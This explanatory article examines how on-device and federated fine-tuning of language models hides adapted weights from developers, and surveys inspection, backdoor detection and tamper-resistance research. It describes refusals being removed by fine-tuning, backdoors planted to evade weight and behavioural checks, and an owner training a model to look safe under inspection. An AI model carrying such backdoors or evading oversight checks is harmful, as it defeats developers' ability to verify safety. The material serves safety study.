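# On-device and federated personalization that developers cannot inspect

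## How a model is adapted on a user's device, and what the developer stops seeing

On-device personalization means training a language model further on a person's own phone or computer, with that person's data, so that its answers suit them better. In federated personalization, many devices each train on their own data, and a server combines the results. People build both kinds of system mainly for privacy, because users do not want to upload the messages and corrections that make good training material. The drawback is that the company that built the model may never hold the weights that produce the answers.

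A phone manufacturer might train an assistant model of about three billion parameters, test it for months, and ship the same model with the operating system on every handset. This shipped version is the base model. Among other things, the testers have confirmed that it declines to help anyone secretly track another person's phone. When an owner turns on personalization, the handset trains each night while charging, using the day's messages and the owner's corrections (drafts the owner rewrote, answers the owner rejected, and a few silly refusals the owner argued with). It stores the result as a small file of extra weights, called a personal adapter, which is applied on top of the base model. Within a week or two, the assistant writes more like its owner. It may also have lost some of its refusals, including sensible ones, but the manufacturer can't tell because it has lost inspection, which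 means direct access to the adapted weights, either to examine them or to run tests on the adapted model.

Phones on sale do not work this way yet. According to *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann, 2026), the models now on phones have the same weights for every user, and any personalization comes from putting some of the user's data in the prompt. But the parts needed to build the overnight assistant exist. The basic training methods are several years old, and since late 2025 several groups have reported using them on phones to train models with billions of parameters.

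### Low-rank adaptation

A language model consists mostly of weight matrices, large grids of numbers that each turn one list of numbers into another. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every entry. For each entry it must also keep a gradient and two further values for the optimizer, the routine that decides how far to move each number, and a phone has no room for all that with a model of this size. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original matrix W₀ frozen and adds to it the product of two thin matrices:

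W = W₀ + BA

Suppose W₀ has 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns, about 9.4 million numbers. At rank 8, B has 3,072 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 3,072 columns. Together they hold 49,152 numbers, about 0.5% as many as W₀. B normally starts at zero, so the adapted model is initially identical to the base model. Training then changes only A and B.

A small adapter can have a large effect on a model's behaviour. In *Heirloom*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained a personal adapter for each of 19 people on the tags that person had given to films. They attached these rank-16 adapters throughout Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters. Each adapter had 17.4 million parameters, roughly 1% of the model's total, and took up 35 megabytes. When they replaced this setup with a newer base model that had only a generic tagging adapter, losing the personal adapters reduced accuracy by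 15.4 percentage points.

In their method, the developer first trains a task adapter on public examples and ships it with the base model. The phone then continues training the adapter on the owner's history. The developer can test the model and adapter before this on-device training begins, but can't test any version it produces.

### Learning from choices

Training on messages teaches a model to imitate its owner. A reward model captures something else, namely which of two answers the owner would rather have. The phone shows a pair of answers, the owner picks one, and a second model learns to give the chosen answer the higher score. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x, with y⁺ the chosen answer and y⁻ the rejected one. The usual training loss, which Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, also use,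 is

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the two answers score the same, the loss is about 0.69. If the chosen answer is two points ahead, it drops to about 0.13. Training on a few hundred choices pushes the gaps in the owner's direction.

The simplest way to use the scores is for the assistant to draft several answers and show the one that scores highest, which changes no weights in the language model. The alternative is to train the language model toward high scores. *FedRLHF* (Fan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) does this with a reward in two parts, R = R⁰ + λH, where R⁰ is a standard reward, H is the owner's feedback, and λ sets how much that feedback counts. Training on this reward could remove a refusal. Suppose R⁰ favours declining the phone-tracking request, but H penalises refusals because the owner marked several silly ones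 as bad. If λ is large enough, the total reward favours complying.

### One round of federated averaging

One owner's choices are few, and developers would like to pool them without collecting them. Federated averaging is the standard method. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs*, set out a round in three steps:

1. The server picks some of the clients (the phones taking part) at random and sends them the current shared weights.
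2. Each chosen client trains those weights for a fixed number of steps on its own data.
3. The clients return their new weights, and the server takes a weighted average, which becomes the shared model for the next round.

For example, one of the model's weights might be 0.50 when a round begins. Three phones train on 100, 100 and 200 examples and return 0.52, 0.46 and 0.54 for that weight. The server averages these values in proportion to each phone's number of examples, which gives 0.515. It does the same for every other weight and then starts the next round, often continuing for hundreds of rounds.

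How much the developer can inspect depends a good deal on what happens after the last round. In the scheme of Wu and colleagues, each client trains a "binary selector", which is similar to a reward model but takes less compute and only picks the better of two answers. The server averages the selectors and uses the result to label pairs of answers to its own prompts. It then trains the language model on those labels by direct preference optimization, a method that makes preferred answers more probable and rejected ones less so. Wu and colleagues note that the model can learn to produce answers the selector prefers without getting any better. But the finished language model is on the developer's server, so the developer can test it like any other, and federated learning doesn't limit inspection in this case.

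Kim and colleagues instead finish by training on each client. They simulated 40 clients with conflicting preferences (elementary or PhD-level answers, humorous or not) and trained one shared reward model over 200 rounds. It predicted clients' choices correctly 50.4% of the time, about chance level. After ten training steps on each client's data, average accuracy was 93.5%.

The opposing preferences cancelled out in the averaging, so the shared model learned what distinguishes the answers but not which to favor. Each client's model learned which kind to prefer in ten local steps that the server never saw. A developer could therefore test the shared model thoroughly and still not know which kind of answer any one client's model would prefer. The experiment shows that a little local training can be enough to determine this preference. It is no evidence that refusals flip as readily, because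 the preferences concerned style and the effect weakened when some groups of clients were larger than others.

### What reaches the developer

For inspection, the only important difference between personalization designs is what reaches the developer. There are four common arrangements.

In the overnight assistant, nothing leaves the device. The manufacturer knows the base model, starting adapter and training code it shipped, but not the training data or the result. Personal changes can also survive a new base model. An adapter fits only the version it was trained on. After an upgrade, a vendor can retrain its own adapters on a server, but it has no data with which to retrain personal ones. Chen and colleagues do this on the phone by training a new adapter on the new base to reproduce the old personal model's answers to a set of stored inputs. They tested the method on film tags, product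 ratings and headlines, but not on refusals. If the old model had stopped refusing requests it should refuse, the method could presumably copy that behaviour onto a base model that the manufacturer has just finished testing.

In plain federated averaging and in FedRLHF, each client sends its individual update to the server. The developer knows the weights it sent out and the change that came back, so it can add the two to reconstruct that client's model exactly, then run any test on it. The reconstructed model is out of date once the client trains again. Sending individual updates also puts privacy at risk. Geyko and colleagues note that the gradients that federated learning sends off a device can be enough to reconstruct the data behind them.

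A third arrangement uses secure aggregation, a protocol that reveals only the sum of the clients' updates to the server. In the example above, the server would receive the overall result that the weight should rise by 0.015, but not the fact that one phone's update lowered it by 0.04. The developer can test the resulting shared model but has no access to any individual client's model.

Last, devices can encrypt their data and send them to an enclave, a hardware-isolated area on a server that even the server's operator should be unable to inspect. Augenstein, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization*, describe this as a newer variant of federated learning, attractive because the heavy computing no longer has to fit on a phone. What the developer sees depends on what the approved code releases. If the code releases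 a shared model, the developer can test it. If the enclave makes a personal adapter and returns it encrypted to its owner, the developer sees no more than if the phone had done the work.

Developers can also combine these arrangements. They may produce a shared model using secure aggregation or an enclave, and each phone may then continue training it alone, where the developer again sees nothing.

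### What phones can train now

Researchers disagree somewhat about whether the overnight assistant is practical. Augenstein and colleagues, most of them at Google, call adapter training generally "computationally infeasible" on phones for state-of-the-art on-device models. They instead propose having a second network, called a hypernetwork, generate the adapter directly from a user's examples. But several other groups have trained adapters on phones and published the timings.

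| Work | Phone or chip | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geyko and colleagues | iPhone 17 Pro | 3 billion parameters, 4-bit | 405 records in 1.74 hours, using 47% of a full charge |
| Geyko and colleagues | iPhone 17 Pro | 8 billion parameters | Out of memory on examples of 512 tokens |
| Chen and colleagues | OnePlus 15 | 4 billion parameters | Adapter moved to a new base model in 38 minutes, using 20% of the battery |

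Model size explains most of the disagreement. Running a model requires memory for its weights and some working space. Training also requires storing every layer's intermediate results until the backward pass uses them. Augenstein and colleagues consider models that barely fit in memory when running. High-end phones have 12 to 16 gigabytes of memory, shared across everything they run, and the weights of one representative model take up 3.2 gigabytes even at 4 bits each, which implies roughly six billion parameters.

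The limit was about the same in the iPhone measurements. iOS shuts down any app that uses much more than 6 gigabytes of memory. The 3-billion-parameter model peaked at 4.1 gigabytes on examples of 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and stayed that low only because the software recomputed intermediate results instead of storing them. The 8-billion-parameter model already reached 5.6 gigabytes at 256 tokens, and only 0.3% of the users' records were that short.

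Memory may not be the hard limit for the smaller models. In *Memory-Efficient Backpropagation for Fine-Tuning LLMs on Resource-Constrained Mobile Devices*, Song and Tang (2025), both at Apple, fine-tuned models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters on an iPhone 15 Pro Max in under one gigabyte of memory. "Infeasible" therefore seems too strong for models of three or four billion parameters, and about right for the largest ones that a phone can run. Apple's current line-up, announced in June 2026, has a 3-billion-parameter model and a 20-billion-parameter model that keeps most of its weights in flash storage and activates between one and four billion at a time. People have trained models the size of the first on phones, but none of these groups tried anything like the second.

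Time and heat are the remaining obstacles. LoRA saves memory, but every training step still passes through the whole frozen model in both directions, and Geyko and colleagues estimate that LoRA removes only about a third of the arithmetic. Their iPhone slowed to half speed within about half an hour as it warmed up, and training on a history of 987 records drained a full battery before it finished. Training time also depends on the graphics chip. Tether's *An Edge-First Generalized LLM LoRA Fine-Tuning Framework for Heterogeneous GPUs* (2025) reports 13 hours for a full training run of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on one phone chip and 61 hours on another.

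But a nightly update does not have to cover years of history. On film-tagging histories with a median of 36 records, the iPhone needed a median of three minutes, and one day's corrections would probably take closer to that. However, iOS allowed the app to train only in the foreground with the screen on. Android is less restrictive. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs*, built nearly the system in the example, a nightly adapter update that runs as a background job on the phone's neural processor. It saves its progress after each optimizer step, pauses when the phone gets warm or the user needs it, and resumes later.

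### What Apple and Microsoft offered

Both companies have let outsiders attach adapters to their on-device models, but these are not personal adapters. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* is a toolkit for app makers that requires a Mac with at least 32 gigabytes of memory or a Linux machine with a graphics processor. The app maker trains one adapter of about 160 megabytes and puts it on a server, and every user of the app downloads the same file. Apple has since dropped the scheme. In the developer-forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit*, the company said that it no longer supports adapters as of version 27 of its operating systems. In another thread, *Download link broken for Foundation Models Adaptor Training Toolkit*, Apple pointed developers to a newer framework called Core AI.

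Microsoft's version is for Phi Silica, the small language model in Windows. According to *LoRA Fine-Tuning for Phi Silica*, the app maker uploads a dataset, preferably of a few thousand examples, and trains an adapter in Microsoft's cloud. Training takes 45 to 60 minutes, and the app maker then downloads the adapter. The *Phi Silica platform card* still describes adapter support as experimental. It also describes a content filter, separate from the model, that screens prompts and answers.

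In both programs, training happens off the user's device, and someone has the adapter before any user does and can test it. In their documentation, Apple tells app makers to evaluate their adapters for safety, and Microsoft tells them to try a wide variety of inputs. With the overnight assistant, nobody can test the adapter before the user has it.

### Drift, removal and tampering

An adapter can lose refusals for quite different reasons, and a safeguard that deals well with one of them may be useless against another.

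The most innocent case is accidental drift, where the owner tunes the model to write better emails and it stops refusing some requests it used to refuse. Microsoft warns app makers that a model tuned on narrow data can lose some of its general abilities, and one person's messages are very narrow data. Updates to the base model can also cause drift. When Chen and colleagues copied old adapters onto an updated base model of the same design, the files loaded without errors, but the resulting model changed 23% of the answers that the old personal model had got right. A test on the phone might well be enough to catch drift, since no one is trying to fool it.

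An owner who wants the safeguards gone can add examples of compliance to the training data, edit the adapter file, or switch off whatever test the phone runs. Because the owner controls the hardware, the developer has to ask how far it can trust any report the phone sends back. It also has to ask how much it would gain by stopping this person, who could download an open-weight model and fine-tune that at home.

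If a third party tampered with the model, the owner, like the developer, would want to detect it. A malicious app, or a jealous partner with five minutes alone with the phone, might swap the adapter for another. An outsider might also send messages written to corrupt the adapter when the phone trains on them. In federated learning, a hostile client can return a doctored update to try to shift the shared model for everyone. The check has to suit the attack. A digital signature on the adapter file would expose a swap, but it wouldn't catch poisoned messages, because the phone would have produced and signed the bad adapter through its normal training.

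## What inspecting an adapter can and cannot establish

Suppose the phone's owner sent last night's adapter to the manufacturer, which could then inspect it fully. The manufacturer could run the adapted model on test prompts (behavioural testing) or search the numbers in A and B for patterns that harmful adapters tend to share (weight analysis). Each method would miss some problems, and how much they miss matters because a substitute for inspection shouldn't have to find what full inspection would not.

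### Serve, repair or withdraw

Companies that fine-tune models for customers on their own servers already have this access. Microsoft screens the customer's training data and tests the finished model for harmful answers before the customer can deploy it. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes checks on all fine-tuned models. However, OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide says the company is winding down its fine-tuning platform and has closed it to new users.

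A behavioural test leads fairly directly to a decision. If the adapted model passes, the developer serves it. If it fails on one kind of request, the developer can add refusals of such requests to the training data and retrain, or withdraw the adapter and return to the base model.

Weight analysis usually gives a reason to look closer at an adapter, but access to the weights also allows repair without retraining. *CSULoRA* (2026) compares a safety-trained model with the same model before safety training, estimates which directions in weight space matter for safety, and uses that estimate to adjust a finished adapter. In experiments with adversarial fine-tuning, the adjustment made attacks succeed much less often and kept most of what the adapter had learned. However, the estimate is only a proxy, and the method has no formal guarantee.

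### What 300 clean answers establish

Say the manufacturer tests the adapted model on 300 independently chosen requests to track someone's phone, and the model declines every one. Let p be the model's true failure rate on requests of this kind. The chance of seeing no failures is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If the failure rate p were 1%, the model's chance of passing would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A higher failure rate would make passing even less likely. This is what it means for the manufacturer to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%.

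For n prompts, setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound on p is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the exact counts as 299 prompts for a bound of 1%, 2,995 for 0.1%, and nearly 300,000 for one in 100,000. Kaur argues against dismissing safety tests as worthless, which seems right for common failures. For rare failures, testing requires too many prompts to be practical, especially here, because a result holds only for the weights tested and the phone produces new ones every night.

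The 5% also adds up over many users. If 10,000 phones each had an adapter that failed on 1% of requests, about 490 of the adapters would pass. An adapter that failed on 0.5% of requests would pass 22% of the time.

All this assumes that the prompts are independent, which test prompts rarely are. Test writers often reword a few templates, and a model that refuses one wording will probably refuse the next. Kaur uses a standard correction, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten wordings per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 1.9. The 300 prompts then count as about 158 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 2%.

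Repeating the same prompt doesn't help much either. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) sampled three answers to each prompt from several models. It found no failures in 81.7% of prompt-model pairs, and a small group of prompts accounted for most of the failures. A tester who left out those prompts would have thought the models much safer than they were.

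### Prompts of another kind

The bound applies only to requests drawn the way the manufacturer drew its 300. Kaur shows why with an extreme case, in which the model fails only on prompts that users write constantly but testers almost never write. Such a model could pass any number of tests. To apply the bound to real use, the developer has to assume that test prompts and user prompts are similar in the ways that affect how often the model fails, and running more test prompts can't justify that assumption.

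In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), fine-tuned models that looked fine on standard evaluations misbehaved when a prompt resembled their training data. Some misbehaved when asked to format their answers as Python strings, even though only 5% of their training mix was insecure code.

A model can become misaligned even when its training data contains nothing bad. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, had a misalignment rate of 31.2% on privacy questions after training on well-behaved examples about privacy, compared with 13% after training on well-behaved examples about safety. The failures stayed mostly within the subject of the training data, so a general safety test could easily miss them.

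A personal adapter learns from its owner's messages, so its failures may well cluster in conversations like the owner's. The manufacturer has no such conversations to test with, even when it has the adapter. A test on the phone could do better here because it could use the owner's messages.

### Looking for harm in the weights

Weight analysis needs no test prompts, which makes it attractive when the developer doesn't know what to ask. Most of the research concerns backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a secret trigger, such as an odd phrase. A tester who doesn't know the trigger will usually see normal behaviour.

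An early backdoor detector, *PEFTGuard* (2024), used a neural network to classify adapters from their weights. More recent detectors often start from singular values, which measure how strongly the product BA stretches its input in different directions. A backdoor is typically a simple rule (one trigger, one response), so it might concentrate the change in a few directions. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues tested this idea in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (2026). For each of four attention matrices in one layer, they computed five statistics, including the largest singular value and its share of the total. They fitted a logistic regression to these 20 numbers, using 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters. The classifier made no mistakes on 100 new adapters, half of them backdoored, and the result was the same for each of three base models with two to three billion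 parameters.

With no misses among 50 backdoored adapters, the true miss rate could still be nearly 6%. The new adapters also had the same two types of trigger as the ones used for fitting.

Other experiments show how badly such methods can do outside familiar conditions. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) measured how much the size of the weight change varies across an adapter's matrices. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) looked for adapters that were trained on reversed human preferences and have no trigger. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) gave a language model a one-page summary of the weight change and a description of the update's purpose, then asked whether the update did anything else that mattered for security. In the table, AUC is the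 chance that a detector scores a random bad adapter above a random clean one, so 0.50 is guessing.

| Work | Familiar case | Result | New case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lelle | Model with 1.5 billion parameters | AUC 1.00 | Model with 7 billion parameters | AUC 0.65 |
| Paul | Adapters trained on reversed preferences | AUC 1.00 | Adapters built without training | AUC 0.00 |
| Bulut | Full fine-tunes of a 270-million-parameter model | Flagged 40 of 47 backdoored, 7 of 320 clean | LoRA adapters for the same model | Flagged 0 of 48 backdoored |

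An AUC of 0.00 means Paul's detector scored every adapter built the second way as healthier than every adapter built the first way. Those adapters made the model produce broken text, so a user would have noticed. But the result shows that a detector can give confidently wrong scores to adapters built by a method that is new to it.

Running the model worked better in both backdoor studies. Bulut gave the same language model a list of the words that each adapter made more likely on six ordinary tasks, and the language model flagged 41 of the 48 backdoored LoRA adapters. Lelle also built a behavioural detector that compares an adapter's answers across a set of opening phrases. It worked on the larger model without adjustment, though it caught only 83–87% of backdoored adapters when none of the phrases resembled the trigger.

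Paul's evidence is the most relevant to accidental drift, but it is mixed. The weight score tracked compliance with harmful requests reasonably well, with a rank correlation of 0.72 across 24 adapters. But the detector also flagged adapters trained to be less helpful, which complied with 15.3% of harmful requests, compared with 11.2% for clean adapters. It seems to have detected unusual training more than harm, and every personal adapter is unusual in its own way. Bulut's method is also hard to apply here, because nobody writes a brief for what a model should learn from one person's messages.

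A manufacturer would also need many labelled adapters to train a detector, and it might make its own. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) proposes screening adapters for image models with detectors trained only on lawful stand-ins. Collecting adapters from users would reduce their privacy, because methods that find harm in the weights can also find other information there. *W2T* (2026), which infers an adapter's capabilities from its weights, warns that such methods could support large-scale profiling and recommends them as aids to analysis, not as final judgments of safety.

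### Backdoors that no practical test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors evade every practical detector. Their example is a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount. The researchers call the backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, can tell the firm's model from an honestly trained one. Better detectors might still catch more of the backdoors that people have tried so far.

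If the bank can run the model but not look inside it, the firm can plant a backdoor in any classifier. It adds a component that treats part of each input as a digital signature and changes the output when the signature is valid. Without the signing key, no efficient algorithm can find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Behavioural testing therefore cannot feasibly detect the backdoor, but someone who examined the weights might notice the component that checks signatures.

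The result for a bank with all the weights is narrower. It covers networks with one hidden layer, in which the first-layer weights gᵢ are random draws and training sets only the output weights wᵢ. The network's answer is the sign of

Σ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ))

The firm runs the prescribed training on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random draws. It takes them from a distribution that looks like ordinary Gaussian noise but has a hidden regularity along one secret direction. Adding the key to an input then shifts each cosine by about half a period, which flips its sign and therefore the answer. To tell these draws from genuine Gaussian draws, the bank would have to solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. A second construction, for networks with a different activation function, relies on the hardness of a statistical problem called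 sparse principal component analysis.

These full-access proofs don't cover language models or LoRA adapters. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) has since proved a similar result for a different kind of backdoor in a class of deep networks, where the first layer is again random and stays fixed during training.

What inspection can establish also depends on how the backdoor got in. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker whose only influence is through the labels on poisoned training examples. Training has to learn the trigger rule from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. A stranger who sends poisoned messages to a phone is roughly in this attacker's position. The argument doesn't cover someone who can write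 the adapter file directly, and Kaneko points to earlier work by Draguns and colleagues that built cryptographic functions into a transformer's weights. Even where the proof applies, it is of limited help, because it concerns reconstructing a trigger from examples of it, and a developer who suspects nothing has no examples.

The theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues applies to backdoors that someone plants deliberately by choosing a secret key and building the model around it. An adapter that lost some refusals while learning to write emails has no key, and nobody has deliberately hidden its failures. They occur at some rate on ordinary prompts, and a test on the right kind of prompt will find them as often as that rate predicts. The theorem is therefore no reason to give up testing for drift.

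It matters more when a malicious app or jealous partner swaps the adapter. It could also matter when an owner, knowing the manufacturer will inspect the file, trains the model to refuse everything until given a password. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) describes the same risk for fine-tuning services, where a model can look completely benign in evaluation and show dangerous capabilities only under conditions the attacker knows.

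### The standard for a substitute

At best, inspection gives the developer a bound on the failure rate for each kind of prompt it tests, plus a fallible check of the weights for signs of a problem. Inspection can't rule out a well-made backdoor, so it would be unfair to reject a substitute merely because it can't either. A substitute should be compared with inspection on which of these findings it reproduces, whether it does so for accidental drift, for an owner removing safeguards or for tampering by a third party, and whom the developer has to trust. With inspection, the developer runs the tests on its own machines and has to trust only that the file it received is the one the phone uses.

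For example, if a phone ran the 300 prompts itself and reported no failures, the developer would get the same 1% bound on drift, provided they trust the phone's software. If the owner has altered that software, the developer can't conclude anything from the report.

Verifying the training could also work better than inspecting the finished model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest this approach so that a dishonest trainer can't pass. They add that the check has to cover the random numbers used in training as well as the code and the data. For a LoRA adapter, those random numbers would normally include the starting values of the matrix A.

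## Hardening the base model against later changes to its weights

The manufacturer has full control of the base model until the phone ships, and could train it so that its refusals survive later changes to the weights. It would then have less need to see the adapter. Researchers use the term tamper resistance for how well a model keeps its safeguards after someone changes its weights, whether the damage is deliberate or accidental. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for tamper resistance, classifies harmless fine-tuning that happens to weaken a model's safeguards as accidental tampering.

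*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) defines tamper resistance with two scores. A safeguard is tamper-resistant if the model's safety score stays high after someone fine-tunes the shipped weights, across a broad range of strong attacks. The shipped model's general ability also has to stay high, because otherwise a developer could satisfy the definition by overwriting the model with random noise.

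Tamper resistance is different from resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals without changing its weights. Tamirisa and colleagues compared the ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a version hardened by circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal activations on harmful requests. Both versions resisted jailbreaks before fine-tuning attacks. Afterward, jailbreaks succeeded 72.5% of the time against the ordinary model and 84.8% against the hardened one. Resistance to jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence about how a model will behave once its weights have changed.

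Developers can also defend a model during fine-tuning, for example by mixing refusals into the training data, or afterwards, by repairing the finished weights as CSULoRA does. Hossain and colleagues point out that both approaches assume central control over the fine-tuning. The overnight assistant is a partial exception, because the manufacturer wrote the training code and could make it add some refusals to each night's data. That might well reduce drift on phones that run the code unchanged. But the manufacturer couldn't confirm that a given phone runs it unchanged, and an owner could delete the refusals. Hardening done before release is already in the weights, so it's present whatever code does the training.

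### Simulating the attack

The best-known hardening method is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which Tamirisa and colleagues introduced. It fine-tunes the model harmfully, over and over, during its own safety training, and adjusts the starting weights so that this fine-tuning fails. The quantity it minimises is

λ₁ · E[ L_safe(attack(θ)) ] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

where E averages over a set of simulated attacks, L_safe is a loss that is low when the attacked model is still safe, L_retain is low when the model keeps its general ability, and the two λs set the balance.

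In the inner loop of each update, the trainer copies the current weights and fine-tunes the copy on harmful data for up to 64 steps. In the outer loop, it computes L_safe on the damaged copy, finds the direction in weight space that would lower it, moves the original weights in that direction, and discards the copy. TAR treats the change made by the attack as a fixed offset, so it can use the gradient at the attacked weights to update the original ones. An exact calculation would have to trace how every original weight affected every step of the attack.

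The retain term is

L_retain = L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h(θ, x) − h(θ₀, x)‖²

The first part is the ordinary next-word loss on harmless text x. The second penalises the model if its internal activations h move away from those of θ₀, the model before this training began.

The choice of L_safe mattered a lot. For keeping a model ignorant of a hazardous subject, the obvious choice, maximizing the attacker's own loss, gave only brief protection. The model learned to make that loss explode for the first few steps, after which the attacker recovered. Training for high entropy instead, so that the attacked model spreads its guesses almost evenly over possible next words, eventually blocked the simulated attacker throughout its run. For refusals, the researchers used the direct preference optimization loss, with refusals as the preferred answers.

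TAR was much better at suppressing biosecurity knowledge than at preserving refusals. An undefended model answered 70.5% of a set of biosecurity questions correctly, while the TAR model averaged 35.2% after 26 different attacks. Guessing would give 25%. In the refusal experiment, TAR reduced the jailbreak success rate after fine-tuning only from 72.5% to 63.9%. General performance dropped substantially in both experiments. Accuracy on unrelated exam questions fell from 67.3% to 54.7% in the biosecurity experiment, and a conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10 in the refusal experiment. Tamirisa and colleagues also report that TAR's robustness varied under parameter-efficient fine-tuning, the family of methods that includes LoRA and the one that matters most for personal adapters.

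### Making harmful training self-destructive

SEAM, from Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, takes another route. It lets the attacker train the model but arranges for harmful training to ruin the model's general ability. Let g_a be the gradient of the loss on harmful question-and-answer pairs and g_b the gradient on harmless ones. One small step of harmful training with learning rate η moves the weights by −η g_a, which changes the harmless loss by approximately

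−η ‖g_a‖ ‖g_b‖ cos(g_a, g_b)

In an ordinary model the cosine may be positive, and then harmful training also makes the model slightly better at harmless tasks. If the cosine is negative, the sign flips. With gradient lengths of 2 and 1, a learning rate of 0.01 and a cosine of −0.5, each step raises the harmless loss by 0.01. SEAM therefore trains the model to make the cosine as negative as possible. The full loss is

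L = L_unlearn + α L_refuse + β cos(g_a, g_b)

L_unlearn makes harmful answers less likely initially, so an attacker needs more training steps and does more damage to the model along the way. L_refuse trains the model to refuse the same harmful questions. Without L_refuse, the model's general ability dropped almost to the level of random guessing before any attack. Minimising the cosine directly would require second derivatives for every pair of weights, which is infeasible for a model with billions of weights, so SEAM estimates the result by comparing gradients at two nearby points.

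SEAM lowered Llama-2-7B's average score on four general benchmarks only slightly, from 51.6% to 50.8%, and the hardened model was about as easy to fine-tune for harmless tasks as the original. To test whether the protection generalised, Wang and colleagues hardened a model using seven categories of harm and attacked it with the others. A moderately strong attack raised the undefended model's harmfulness score from 5.0% to 78.5%, while the SEAM model's score fell from 3.8% to 1.5%. The strongest attack left the SEAM model's harmfulness score at zero but cut its general score to 26.6%.

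Collapse is a limited deterrent, though, because someone who has the weights can restore the original copy and try again with gentler settings. On a phone, they only need to delete the adapter. SEAM's protection therefore depends on no settings making the model both harmful and capable. Wang and colleagues call a model compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10% while its general score stays above 30%, and none of the attacks in their main comparison achieved both. But in the test with unfamiliar categories, the weakest attack produced 11.7% harmfulness with a general score of 49.7%, which meets their definition. They also acknowledge that attacks designed to preserve ability while targeting a specific harm need more study.

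### Leaving the knowledge out

TAR and SEAM start from a model that has already learned the harmful material. A developer can instead remove that material from the pretraining data, the text a model first learns from. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this for biology that could help someone build a weapon. Their filter searched each document for blocked terms, and in one version a small classifier rechecked the flagged documents. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. They then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the remaining text.

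The filtered models scored far lower on questions about the removed subject, with no visible loss elsewhere. They also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, over ten times as much as the post-training defences in the comparison could withstand. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with ordinary encyclopedia text, a test more relevant to personalization. The filtered models' scores on the dangerous subject still did not rise, but circuit breaking, which had suppressed the same knowledge in an unfiltered model, quickly stopped working.

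The difference comes from whether fine-tuning has to add knowledge the model lacks. A model that refuses to explain something usually still has the explanation in its weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, recounts the view that safety fine-tuning adds a behavioural "wrapper" around abilities that remain. Removing the wrapper only requires changing which answer the model tends to give, and a few examples on almost any subject can do that. A fact that was never in the weights has to come from the new training data. An owner's emails don't contain virology protocols, so no amount of training on them will teach the model those protocols.

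Filtering training data can't replace refusals. To stop an assistant from helping someone track a partner's phone, a developer would have to remove everything about finding phones, including what people need when they lose their own. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to comply. Filtered models can also use dangerous information placed in the prompt, so web search gives an assistant back some of what the filter removed.

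Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, later used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous field and removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. Filtering became more effective as models grew. At 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model could match the filtered one's medical ability with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. Filtering also didn't interfere with later refusal training, a concern that earlier work on toxic text had raised.

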